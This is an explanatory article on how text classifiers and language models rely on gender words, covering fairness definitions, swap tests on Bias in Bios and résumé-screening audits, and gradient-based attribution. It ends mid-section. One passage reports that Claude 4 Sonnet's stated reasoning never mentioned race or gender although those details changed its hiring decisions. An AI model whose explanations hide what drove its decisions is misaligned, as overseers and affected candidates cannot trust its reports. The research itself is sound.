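# Gender-word reliance in text classifiers and how interpretability tools test for it

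## What it means for a text classifier to use gender words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and recruiters can use them to sort candidates by profession. A classifier learns from training texts whose categories are already known. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match those categories as often as possible. The model tends to pick up any regularity that improves the match, including ones that would be hard to justify using. If most of the surgeons in the training texts are men, the word "he" becomes weak evidence that somebody is a surgeon.

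A classifier that uses gender words can give two people with the same record different answers because one is called "he" and the other "she". This violates anti-classification, the fairness rule that a decision must not depend on a protected attribute such as gender or race. It is hard to tell whether a particular classifier breaks this rule, because a neural network may contain millions of numbers, none of them labeled "gender", and the text itself mentions gender in many places.

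### Predicting an occupation from a biography

One example is the task of guessing a person's occupation from a short biography. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for this task from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with two capitalised words (a likely name) followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens long. Tokens are the units into which a program splits text before processing it, usually words and punctuation marks, and in many newer models fragments of words.

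The opening sentence states the occupation, so the team removed it and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, the removed sentence calls Nancy Lee a registered nurse. The remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in patient support, diabetes and weight loss surgery. It also contains the words "She" and "Nancy".

English biographies on the web are mostly in the third person, so the team inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. These labels are binary, and the team acknowledged that they erase people who do not fit two categories. The team also drew up a short list of gender words, which state gender outright: the subject's first name, *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*. The list does not include words like "husband" and "women's", which correlate with gender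 but are not a name, pronoun or title of the subject. Such words are usually called proxies.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on these texts. The simplest uses a "bag of words", a long row of ones and zeros recording which words of the vocabulary occur in the biography, with no regard to their order. For each occupation *y* the classifier adds up a score,

z_y = b_y + Σ_w β_(y,w) · x_w

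where x_w is 1 if the word *w* occurs and 0 if it does not, β_(y,w) is the weight that training has given to that word for that occupation, and b_y is a constant. A standard function then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the occupation with the highest probability is the prediction. The second classifier replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words with similar uses have similar lists, and averages the lists. The third is a neural network that processes the embeddings in sequence, forwards and backwards. Its last step, the softmax function, turns 28 scores into 28 probabilities that sum to one.

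In the bag-of-words model, anyone can look up the effect of a gender word. Replacing "she" with "he" and keeping everything else the same changes the surgeon score by the weight of "he" minus the weight of "she". If the two weights are equal for every occupation, the replacement has no effect. (A real biography would also need "her" changed to "his" and the first name changed, and the effects add up.) In the neural network, the effect of "she" depends on the words around it, so it can't be calculated by subtracting one fixed weight from another.

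A classifier relies on gender words if changing only those words in a text would change its predicted label or its probabilities. The probabilities can change without changing the label. For example, if the probability of "surgeon" drops from 0.62 to 0.58, the predicted occupation may stay the same. A recruiter who looks only at the label would not notice the drop, but one who ranks candidates by probability would move this candidate down the list.

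### The rule and its two strengths

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, state anti-classification as a formula. They describe a person by a list of visible attributes *x* and split the list into a protected part and an unprotected part, x = (x_p, x_u). Gender would go into the protected part, and a loan applicant's credit history into the unprotected part. A decision rule *d* takes the whole list and returns an action, such as granting or refusing the loan. The rule satisfies anti-classification if

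d(x) = d(x′) for all x, x′ such that x_u = x′_u.

Anti-classification requires that two cases get the same decision if they differ only in their protected parts. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote this condition for decisions with two outcomes, but it applies equally to decisions with 28. If the cases are biographies and the protected parts are the gender words, two texts that differ only in their gender words must receive the same predicted occupation. A classifier that gives them different predictions shows anti-classification bias.

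The words "for all" make this a strict condition. One pair of biographies with different predictions shows that a classifier violates it, but even a thousand pairs with equal predictions can't prove that the classifier meets it, because an untested pair might still get different predictions. In practice, researchers ask how often a classifier violates the condition and by how much.

In another respect the condition is weak, because it restricts only the use of the protected attribute itself and allows the use of anything correlated with it. Until the 1960s, for example, American officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, though the tests did not mention race. Several researchers have therefore proposed stronger rules that also bar proxies, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a proxy. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every variable in common use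 correlates at least a little with group membership, and that some strongly correlated variables, such as education in hiring, are still legitimate grounds for a decision. Legal definitions tend to depend on whether the decision maker intended one trait to stand in for another, and intent is an awkward concept to apply to a trained model.

Biographies have the same difficulty. "Husband" is an easy case because it has almost nothing to do with anyone's profession. But a word like "obstetrics" may well correlate with the person's gender, and it is also good evidence of their profession. A strong form of the rule needs some principle for excluding "husband" and keeping "obstetrics". The weak form needs no such principle, but it allows both.

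Even the weak form is harder to apply to text than to a table. A bank's table of loan applicants may have a "gender" column, and an analyst can delete it or flip its values. In a biography, the same information is spread across the first name, the pronouns, perhaps a title, and, more faintly, the choice of subjects and phrases. The analyst has to decide which of these to count, in practice by writing a list of words, and the conclusion about the classifier can depend on that list. A list also matches words by spelling, regardless of whom they refer to, so it would include a "she" in a surgeon's biography that refers to a patient or a co-author.

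In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the problem to the fact that researchers devised most fairness metrics for settings such as health care, where records state which group a person belongs to. Text often lacks this information, so the analyst must either estimate it, which raises problems of privacy and consent, or use a signal such as the gender of a pronoun. The group a text is about is easier to identify than the group its author belongs to, and more research deals with it.

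Matching cases are also harder to find in text than in loan records. Among a hundred thousand loan applicants there may be a man and a woman with the same income, debts and history, but two real biographies hardly ever match word for word except in their pronouns. A tester therefore has to make the second biography by editing the first, which is called a swap test. The test shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the words of another gender, but not what would happen to a person of another gender, whose biography would probably differ in other ways too.

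### Equal treatment and equal error rates

Many studies of bias measure the errors a classifier makes for each group rather than its use of gender words. Corbett-Davies and Goel define classification parity as the requirement that a measure of this kind be equal across groups. The measure can be anything computed from a table of decisions against true outcomes, such as the share of innocent people the system flags, the share of true cases it misses, or the proportion of positive decisions.

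For occupations, the usual measure is the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. With gender words left in, the bag-of-words classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so anyone recruiting from its output would see a smaller share of women among surgeons than there actually was.

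A gap of this kind shows that something differs between the groups, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender words, because a classifier can satisfy either rule while breaking the other. A classifier that never receives a gender word may still do worse on female surgeons if they describe their work differently from male surgeons, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that large gaps remained in some occupations after they removed the gender words. Equal error rates can also require a system to use gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite an earlier proof that, among decision rules with equal false positive rates across groups, the one with the greatest overall benefit explicitly uses group membership to set a different threshold for each group. They also argue that an accurate system should be expected to produce unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups.

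Balkır and colleagues connect the two rules to a distinction from research on organisations between outcome fairness, which concerns the results that different groups receive, and procedural fairness, which concerns how the system reaches those results. For a program that sorts CVs, outcome fairness might mean equal acceptance rates for men and women, while procedural fairness might mean that the program uses only features related to skill and ignores names and pronouns. Anti-classification belongs in spirit with procedural fairness, but the fit is imperfect because its formula mentions only inputs and decisions. A tester can therefore check it without examining the model's internals, and Balkır and colleagues count comparisons of edited texts among the measures of outcome fairness. A swap test can show that gender words affected a prediction, but finding out how they did so requires some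 access to the model's workings.

Balkır and colleagues relate the same distinction to two kinds of discrimination in law. In American law, these are disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate "because of" a person's sex. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, links that phrase to but-for causation, meaning that the employer would have acted differently had it not been for the person's sex. The ban on disparate treatment remains in force. The but-for test is close to the anti-classification test for a classifier, although the law applies to an employer's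 conduct and the anti-classification formula applies to a program's output.

The law on disparate impact is less settled. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs to which neither was significantly related. Under the statute, as amended in 1991, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff may then point to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The federal government has been withdrawing its support for the doctrine. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025), made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".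 The Office of Legal Counsel now holds that such liability can reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that employers need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not change the statute, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law remain available. Federal enforcement has nonetheless shifted towards disparate treatment, to which a classifier's use of gender words is most directly relevant.

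European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. In employment, Directive 2006/54/EC governs the equal treatment of men and women. Training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, illustrate direct discrimination with an AI system whose preset criteria automatically exclude women from an application process. Their example of indirect discrimination is a company that hires only developers who are at least 1.75 metres tall. A 2026 European Commission report makes algorithmic discrimination a focus of enforcement, but it covers the directive on racial equality, not the one on gender.

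### Readable, represented, used

Discussions of bias in language models often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that gender can be inferred from a text, that a model represents gender, and that a model uses gender to make its prediction.

Whether gender can be read from a biography is a fact about the data. A person, or a second program trained for the purpose, can easily guess the subject's gender if the biography contains "she", and can do so to some degree without any gender words because proxies for gender remain. These guesses depend only on the text, so they don't show what an occupation classifier does with it.

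A neural network turns a biography into an internal vector of numbers, *h*, and calculates its scores from that vector. The model represents gender if an analyst can recover the subject's gender from *h*. Gender may be recoverable even when the task doesn't need it, because embeddings are learned from large collections of ordinary writing, in which "she" and "he" tend to appear near different words.

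The claim about use is a claim about what would happen under a change: alter the gender, hold the rest fixed, and the output moves. A small calculation shows how far this can come apart from representation. Suppose the last layer of the network computes its scores as z = Wh + b, where *W* is a table of weights. Suppose also that the subject's gender shifts *h* by a fixed amount in one direction *v*, so that h = h₀ + g·v, with *g* equal to +1 for one gender and −1 for the other. The scores are then

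z = Wh₀ + g·Wv + b.

If Wv is zero, the term containing *g* disappears and gender has no effect on any score. The network still represents gender, because *g* can be read directly from *h*, but does not use it. If Wv differs between occupations, changing *g* raises some scores relative to others, which changes the probabilities.

If changing the gender words in a biography changes the prediction, then those words carried a signal and something inside the model must have responded to it. Finding that the signal exists, or that the model's internal numbers contain it, does not show that the prediction depends on it. Using gender words also differs from using gender through proxies such as "husband". A classifier that responds to "husband" but ignores "she" satisfies the weak form of anti-classification but violates a form that bars such proxies.

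### When blindness does harm

Some critics accept all these definitions but reject the rule. The best-known argument, from Corbett-Davies and Goel, concerns risk scores in criminal courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, does not take gender into account. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score must therefore overstate the risk for women. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of the women with a COMPAS score of seven went on to reoffend, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

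Suppose a court detains everyone whose chance of reoffending is at least 50%. A man with a risk score of seven is above that line and a woman with the same score is below it, but a judge who sees only the score must treat them alike. The court would then detain comparatively low-risk women while releasing men who pose a greater risk. A tool that took account of gender could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason, and its Supreme Court has upheld the practice on the ground that it promotes accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this argument also settles the dispute over proxies, because if a fair decision sometimes has to consider gender itself, there is little point in policing everything that correlates with it. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a later version of the work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler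 and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to both families of fairness definition, those that limit the influence of protected traits and those that limit disparities. They argue that policies satisfying either kind typically do worse than some available alternative on every goal at stake.

The argument is sound for the case it describes, but it depends on gender adding information about the outcome beyond what the other features supply. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that a designer can safely leave gender out when it adds none.

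Occupations do not automatically meet the exemption. Gender correlates with profession in these data, where more than 85% of the surgeons are men. When the rest of a biography leaves open whether its subject is a surgeon or has some other medical job, "he" makes surgeon more likely, so using the word can improve a classifier's average score. But gender words seem to add very little once the classifier has the rest of the text, because a biography that describes operations and a surgical residency already identifies a surgeon. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the gender words, the overall accuracy of their classifiers stayed roughly the same.

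The two cases also differ in whom the errors affect. A risk score that ignores gender errs against women as a group, and using gender corrects the error. In the occupation task, a classifier that relies on gender errs mostly on people in professions where their own gender is rare, such as a female surgeon whose pronouns count as evidence against her being a surgeon. Her profession is already a fact, and the text describes it, whereas a court predicting a future offence has only rates to go on. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it natural to expect the same prediction for a man and a woman with identical biographies, and for this task it is hard to see what benefit of using pronouns would justify giving that up. A classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a doctor's notes would be different, since some diseases are much more common in one sex and a model that ignores gender could miss them.

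## Swapping and deleting gender words

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on gender words is to change them and run it again. A tester only has to submit texts and read the outputs, so the test works on both a bag-of-words model and a commercial language model behind a paid interface. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the test to an experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, then counted the callbacks.

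### The test on one biography

An invented biography of a nurse named Nancy Lee illustrates the test. With its opening sentence removed, the biography begins "She graduated from Lehigh University". The tester first decides which words to count as gender words. By the list that De-Arteaga and colleagues drew up, this text has two, "She" and "Nancy". The tester then writes a second version, changing "She" to "He" and either replacing "Nancy" with a man's name such as "Daniel" or deleting it to avoid choosing a name. Everything else stays the same. The tester runs both versions through the same trained classifier and compares the outputs.

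Suppose the classifier predicts "nurse" for the original and "physician" for the swapped version. Only the gender words differ, so they caused the change, and this one pair is enough to violate anti-classification. The classifier also relies on gender words if the label stays "nurse" and only its probability changes.

### Measuring the change

To learn how often this happens, a tester repeats the comparison over many texts. The simplest summary is the share of predictions that flip:

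flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(x_i) ≠ ŷ(x_i′)]

Here x_i is the i-th of N texts, x_i′ is its swapped version, ŷ is the predicted label, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The other usual summary is the average change in score:

average change = (1/N) Σ [f(x_i, male) − f(x_i, female)]

where f is the probability of one chosen class, such as "surgeon" or "invite to interview". A positive average means that male words raise the score.

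The flip rate doesn't show the direction of the change, and it depends on how many texts are near the border between two labels. A very confident classifier may rarely flip even if gender words change its scores. The average change in score captures smaller shifts and shows their direction, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging the absolute differences prevents this but loses the direction.

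Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the swap test into a formal condition. They worked on classifiers that flag toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones, and they used a list of 50 identity terms that covers groups such as religions and sexual orientations, so it is much wider than a list of gender words. Let A be the list, and let Φ(x) be the set of all texts that result from exchanging one listed term in *x* for another. A classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if

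|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for all texts x and all x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference the tester is willing to tolerate. With ε set to zero, and with A containing only gender words, this is the anti-classification rule applied to scores. Since real classifiers seldom meet it exactly, Garg and colleagues also define a gap, which is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped versions of a text and then over all texts that contain a listed term. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Across short, harmless forum comments its average gap was 0.140.

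A close relative is individual unfairness, which Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compute for hate speech detectors:

IU(x) = | f_ŷ(x) − (1/(k−1)) Σ_(g′≠g) f_ŷ(x^(g′)) |

The text *x* mentions group *g*, one of *k* groups, and x^(g′) is the version rewritten for another group. The function f_ŷ is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original. With two genders the sum has a single term, so individual unfairness is the absolute difference in this probability between the two versions. This matches the gap of Garg and colleagues.

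With three or more groups, the two measures can give different results. Suppose a comment about Christians scores 0.5, the version about Muslims 0.7 and the version about Jews 0.3. The average absolute gap is 0.2, but individual unfairness is zero, because the formula averages the scores of the two rewritten versions before comparing them with the original score.

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on a large collection of online comments, using a list of gendered terms that goes beyond names, pronouns and titles. They found an average individual unfairness for gender of 0.66 percentage points in BERT, an older language model that they trained further on the task, and 2.41 in Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that they only prompted. A lower score on a swap test does not guarantee more equal error rates. When they added swapped copies of the comments to BERT's training data, its individual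 unfairness fell to 0.50, but their measure of the disparity in false positive rates between the genders rose from 0.03 to 2.00.

### Swaps on the occupation classifiers of 2019

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subjects' first names from the 99,335 biographies in their test set, swapped the other gender words for their counterparts, and compared the new predictions with the old ones. Predictions changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with the averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent neural network. All three classifiers violated anti-classification, but the rest of the text determined the great majority of their predictions.

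The flips counted here may come from the missing first name rather than the swapped pronouns, because only the original version of each biography includes the name. Names are gender words too, but they also carry other information. Comparing two nameless versions, one with "he" and one with "she", would have separated the two effects.

To find out which occupations the bag-of-words classifier mixed up because of gender words, the team selected biographies that it labelled incorrectly as written but correctly after the swap. Of the female rappers in this group, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. It had labelled 8.5% of the female pastors as teachers and 6.5% of the female software engineers as professors. Of the female surgeons, it had labelled 4.8% as professors and 3.8% as physicians.

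The largest figure for men was 7.1%, for paralegals labelled as attorneys. The next largest were 4.7% for interior designers labelled as architects, 4.3% for dietitians labelled as professors, 3.5% for interior designers labelled as photographers, and 3.3% for yoga teachers labelled as teachers.

These percentages cover only people whose occupation the classifier got wrong before the swap and right after it. They exclude everyone whom it labelled correctly before the swap, so they do not mean that it mistakes one female rapper in seven for a model. The figures are useful for ranking confusions, and the ranking is plausible because the pairs are mostly similar occupations, where a pronoun can change the classifier's choice.

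### Deleting the words

A tester can also delete the gender words, which gives a neutral version to compare with the male and female ones. (Deleting them before training, so that the classifier never learns from them, is a different experiment.) Swapping compares only the male and female versions, so a tester can't use it to distinguish a bonus for one gender from a penalty for the other, or to detect an effect that both genders share.

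*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of language models that rate résumés, compared résumés with and without names and found effects shared by men's and women's names. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate significantly lower when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either. A version of DeepSeek raised its ratings only for women's names. A swap test would have detected the DeepSeek effect but not the Gemini or Claude effects.

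Deleting gender words gives weaker evidence about gender than swapping them, because deletion can make the text unusual. Few résumés lack a name, and "graduated from Lehigh University" has no subject. If the output changes, the classifier may be responding to the missing words rather than to gender. Both versions in a swap test are equally complete, so a difference in output points more clearly to gender.

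Replacing names with a placeholder can lead a model to refuse requests. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used a privacy filter to replace each name with a marker for "private person", and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 42% of the resulting requests.

### First names in redacted biographies

Large language models can classify biographies without any training on the task, because a user can ask for the person's occupation. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used this to test first names in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. For each of the 28 occupations in the dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues, they sampled 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, with names and pronouns already redacted. They inserted each of 470 first names into each of these 7,560 texts, which makes 3,553,200 prompts per model. They tested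 four fairly small, openly available models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families.

The team used American birth records to find what share of each name's bearers were women. The names ranged from almost entirely male to almost entirely female, with some ambiguous ones in between. For each name, the team computed the true positive rate in each occupation, then calculated the correlation between a name's share of women and its true positive rate. Every name went into the same biographies, so differences in the rate between names cannot come from differences between careers.

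With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. Women make up about 24% of the pastors in the dataset and 93% of the dietitians, so the model predicted the occupation more reliably when the name fitted the stereotype. One pastor's biography described a writer of religious books for sports fans. The model predicted "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete.

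This kind of correlation measures how consistently recognition rises or falls with the femininity of a name, not by how much, so a small effect can produce a high correlation if it is regular. Because the correlations have opposite signs in different occupations, a single average over all occupations would offset the advantage of women's names among dietitians against their disadvantage among pastors.

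### Language models that screen résumés

Most recent swap tests concern hiring, where the model chooses between "invite" and "reject" or gives a rating. The largest is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which used about 6,000 real American job postings and created pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had identical qualifications, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview.

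The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve models advanced women significantly more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues also counted the pairs in which only one candidate got a "yes". The flip rate is the number of these pairs divided by the total number of pairs.

| Model | Released | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Gap in points (men minus women) | Flip rate |
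|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 499 | 586 | −0.18 | 2.3% |

Gemini-2.5-flash has almost no gap, but changing the name altered its decision in 3,759 pairs, a larger share than for GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that favoured men. Llama-3.1-8B has a modest gap but the highest flip rate in the audit. An employer who cares about the proportion of women invited may be content with Gemini's result, but anti-classification applies to each pair, so rejecting a man in one pair doesn't make up for rejecting a woman in another.

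A flip does not necessarily mean that the model used gender. Some of those pairs may reflect a preference for women in certain jobs and men in others, but the two candidates also had different names, and a model might treat even "Emily" and "Anne" differently. Some flips may also be noise, which Hoffstedde and colleagues happened to measure because their privacy filter made the male and female versions of each prompt identical. Even with their randomness set to zero, the models gave the two identical prompts the same score only 83% of the time.

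A good audit therefore includes a control, such as exchanging one man's name for another or changing an irrelevant detail, and compares its effect on the output with that of gender swaps. *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, a study of language models in hiring, found that models that retrieve résumés for a job posting could be about as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to edits of gender or race. The 2019 bag-of-words classifier doesn't have this problem with noise, since it always gives identical texts identical predictions.

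Hoffstedde and colleagues ran a test in Japanese, asking five models to rate 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 pairs of male and female first names, all with the common surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The difference was largest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard name and gender only reduced the average difference to 0.137.

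Deleting the names removed nearly the whole effect, and Hoffstedde and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect came from the names. But the two versions differed only in the names, so deleting them could hardly have produced another result. The swap had already shown that the names mattered.

Other audits have also found a preference for female candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice with the names exchanged, so that differences between the CVs couldn't favor either gender. Nearly all the models chose the female candidate more often.

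Results depend heavily on the prompt, though. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found very little bias with short, artificial prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

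They also read the reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for 63 résumés where its decision changed when the candidate's demographic details were swapped. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed that these details affected the decisions.

Not every study finds a preference for women. In a study led by Kyra Wilson, reported by HR Dive in 2024, AI tools ranked 550 real résumés and favoured women's names only 11% of the time. The favoured gender can also change within one study, depending on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them then recommended lower pay for the women. Gao and colleagues suspect that later rounds of training, meant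 to make models better behaved, pushed them from favouring men to favouring women. The dates fit that explanation, but their experiment compares finished models, so it can't isolate the cause.

### What can go wrong with the edit

Some English gender words have more than one counterpart. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her patients" and to "him" in "a colleague recommended her", while "his" can become "her" or "hers". A program that always replaces "her" with "his" will produce "a colleague recommended his". People overlook this error, but it changes the score of a bag-of-words model, which has separate weights for "his" and "him". The tester needs software that recognises each word's grammatical role, or a person to check the results. The tester must also choose whether to replace "Mr", which does not indicate marital status, with "Mrs", which does, or "Ms", which does not.

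A swapping or deletion test can only detect reliance on the words in its list. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier on texts in which a single neutral token replaced 35 identity terms, so its gap on those terms was necessarily zero. A test using only those terms would have shown no bias, but on terms left off the list the classifier's gap was 0.090, against 0.091 for the ordinary classifier.

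First names cause the most trouble because they signal more than gender. In the pastor's biography above, Khadijah is a name with Muslim associations in a text about Christian devotion, so religion could explain the model's answer just as well as gender. Margarete and Logan probably suggest different generations, and other names suggest a social class. Names can also signal race, and in the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

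Gender and race can also interact. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by researchers of their own large experiment, reports that leading models favoured female candidates but disadvantaged Black men. The effect of using a man's name therefore depends on which name the tester picks. Properties with no social meaning can interfere too. An and colleagues note that language models treat names differently according to how common they are and how many tokens they take up.

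Researchers limit this in several ways. An and colleagues used hundreds of names from four racial and ethnic groups, so that the peculiarities of any one name matter less. Gao and colleagues paired men's and women's names within the same racial group. Hoffstedde and colleagues matched names by popularity and corrected for length, since Japanese women's names tend to be shorter. In half of their experiments, Gerszberg and colleagues used 25 gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". In two of the models they tested, the pay gap was about twice as large with stated pronouns as with gendered names, so the choice of signal affects the size of the result. Few other audits have tested "they".

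Some swaps make a text false or strange. The phrase "the first woman to lead the department" makes no sense after "he was". If the tester leaves proxies alone, "she lives with her husband" becomes "he lives with his husband", which makes sense but also changes the person's apparent sexual orientation. One of the dietitian biographies in An and colleagues' paper mentions a pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". The model predicted "personal trainer" when the name was Duc or Hunter and "dietitian" when it was Laquinta or Bonnie, and it is hard to know how much the clash between name and text contributed. Garg and colleagues measured their gaps only on comments of at most ten tokens, partly because substitutions are more likely to make sense in short texts.

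They also point out that some pairs should get different answers. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity classifier that scores them equally is wrong. Such asymmetric pairs should be rare when the task is to name an occupation, since changing a nurse's pronoun doesn't change the nurse's occupation.

### A different text or a different person

A swap test measures how changing the gender words in a text affects a classifier's prediction. It doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the person described were of another gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that second question arguably more interesting, but answering it would require changing everything else that correlates with gender.

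If Nancy Lee had been a man, he might have chosen another profession or another specialty within nursing, or described the same career differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn profiles in which women presented their accomplishments more modestly than men. Replacing "She" with "He" changes neither the career nor the way it is described. Nobody knows what Lee's biography would have looked like if she had been a man, so the classifier can't be tested on it.

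Garg and colleagues see the narrower question as an advantage. Some social scientists doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping the rest of their life fixed, because race has shaped so much of that life, whereas changing a word in a text is well defined and anyone can repeat it. Changing a word also matches the weak form of anti-classification.

A classifier can pass every swap test and still treat women and men differently because of what their texts contain. Karvonen and Marks showed this for race. They removed names and other identifying details from résumés, which left nothing for a name-swap test to change, and added only membership of a college's alumni network. Several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from predominantly White ones.

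## How attribution extracts the influential words of one prediction

An attribution method gives each word or token in a text a number, the attribution score, for its contribution to one prediction. A tester can then compare the scores of "she" and "patient", and may notice an influential word that a swap test would miss because nobody had thought to put it on the list of words to swap. Attribution methods define "contribution" differently, so they can give the same word different scores without any of them being wrong.

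An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, makes the differences visible. It estimates the probability that a biography describes a nurse, and it has weights for only four words:

z = −1.0 + 1.2·she − 0.8·he + 1.5·patient + 0.3·graduated

As in the bag-of-words model, each word is represented as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The result *z* is a logit, a score that can be any number, which the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability. The text contains "she", "patient" and "graduated", so its logit is 2.0 and its probability is 0.88. Deleting "she" lowers the logit to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, and replacing "she" with "he" lowers them to 0 and 0.50, which shows that this classifier relies on gender words.

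### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest attribution method is occlusion. A program deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deleting "she" lowers the classifier's output probability from 0.881 to 0.690, so the word scores 0.191. The method is in effect the deletion test for gender words, applied to every word in turn. It requires only the classifier's output probabilities and takes one run for the full text plus one for each word, or 73 runs for a 72-word biography.

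Occlusion measures how the prediction changes when one word is removed and all the others stay. Like the deletion test, it can produce unnatural texts. Replacing the word with a neutral token helps a little, but then the tester has to choose the token.

### Following the slope

Gradient methods score words without editing the text. The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the slope ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that number. For the nurse classifier, the slope is p(1 − p) times the word's weight, so "she" scores 0.105 × 1.2 = 0.126. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internal numbers, but a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, scores every word.

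A gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change, but a word is either present or absent. The logistic curve flattens as the probability approaches 1, so the slope at 0.88 understates the effect of removing "she". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an extreme example of how a gradient can miss a feature that the model uses. In it, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

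A common variant, input times gradient, multiplies the slope by the input's value:

a_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

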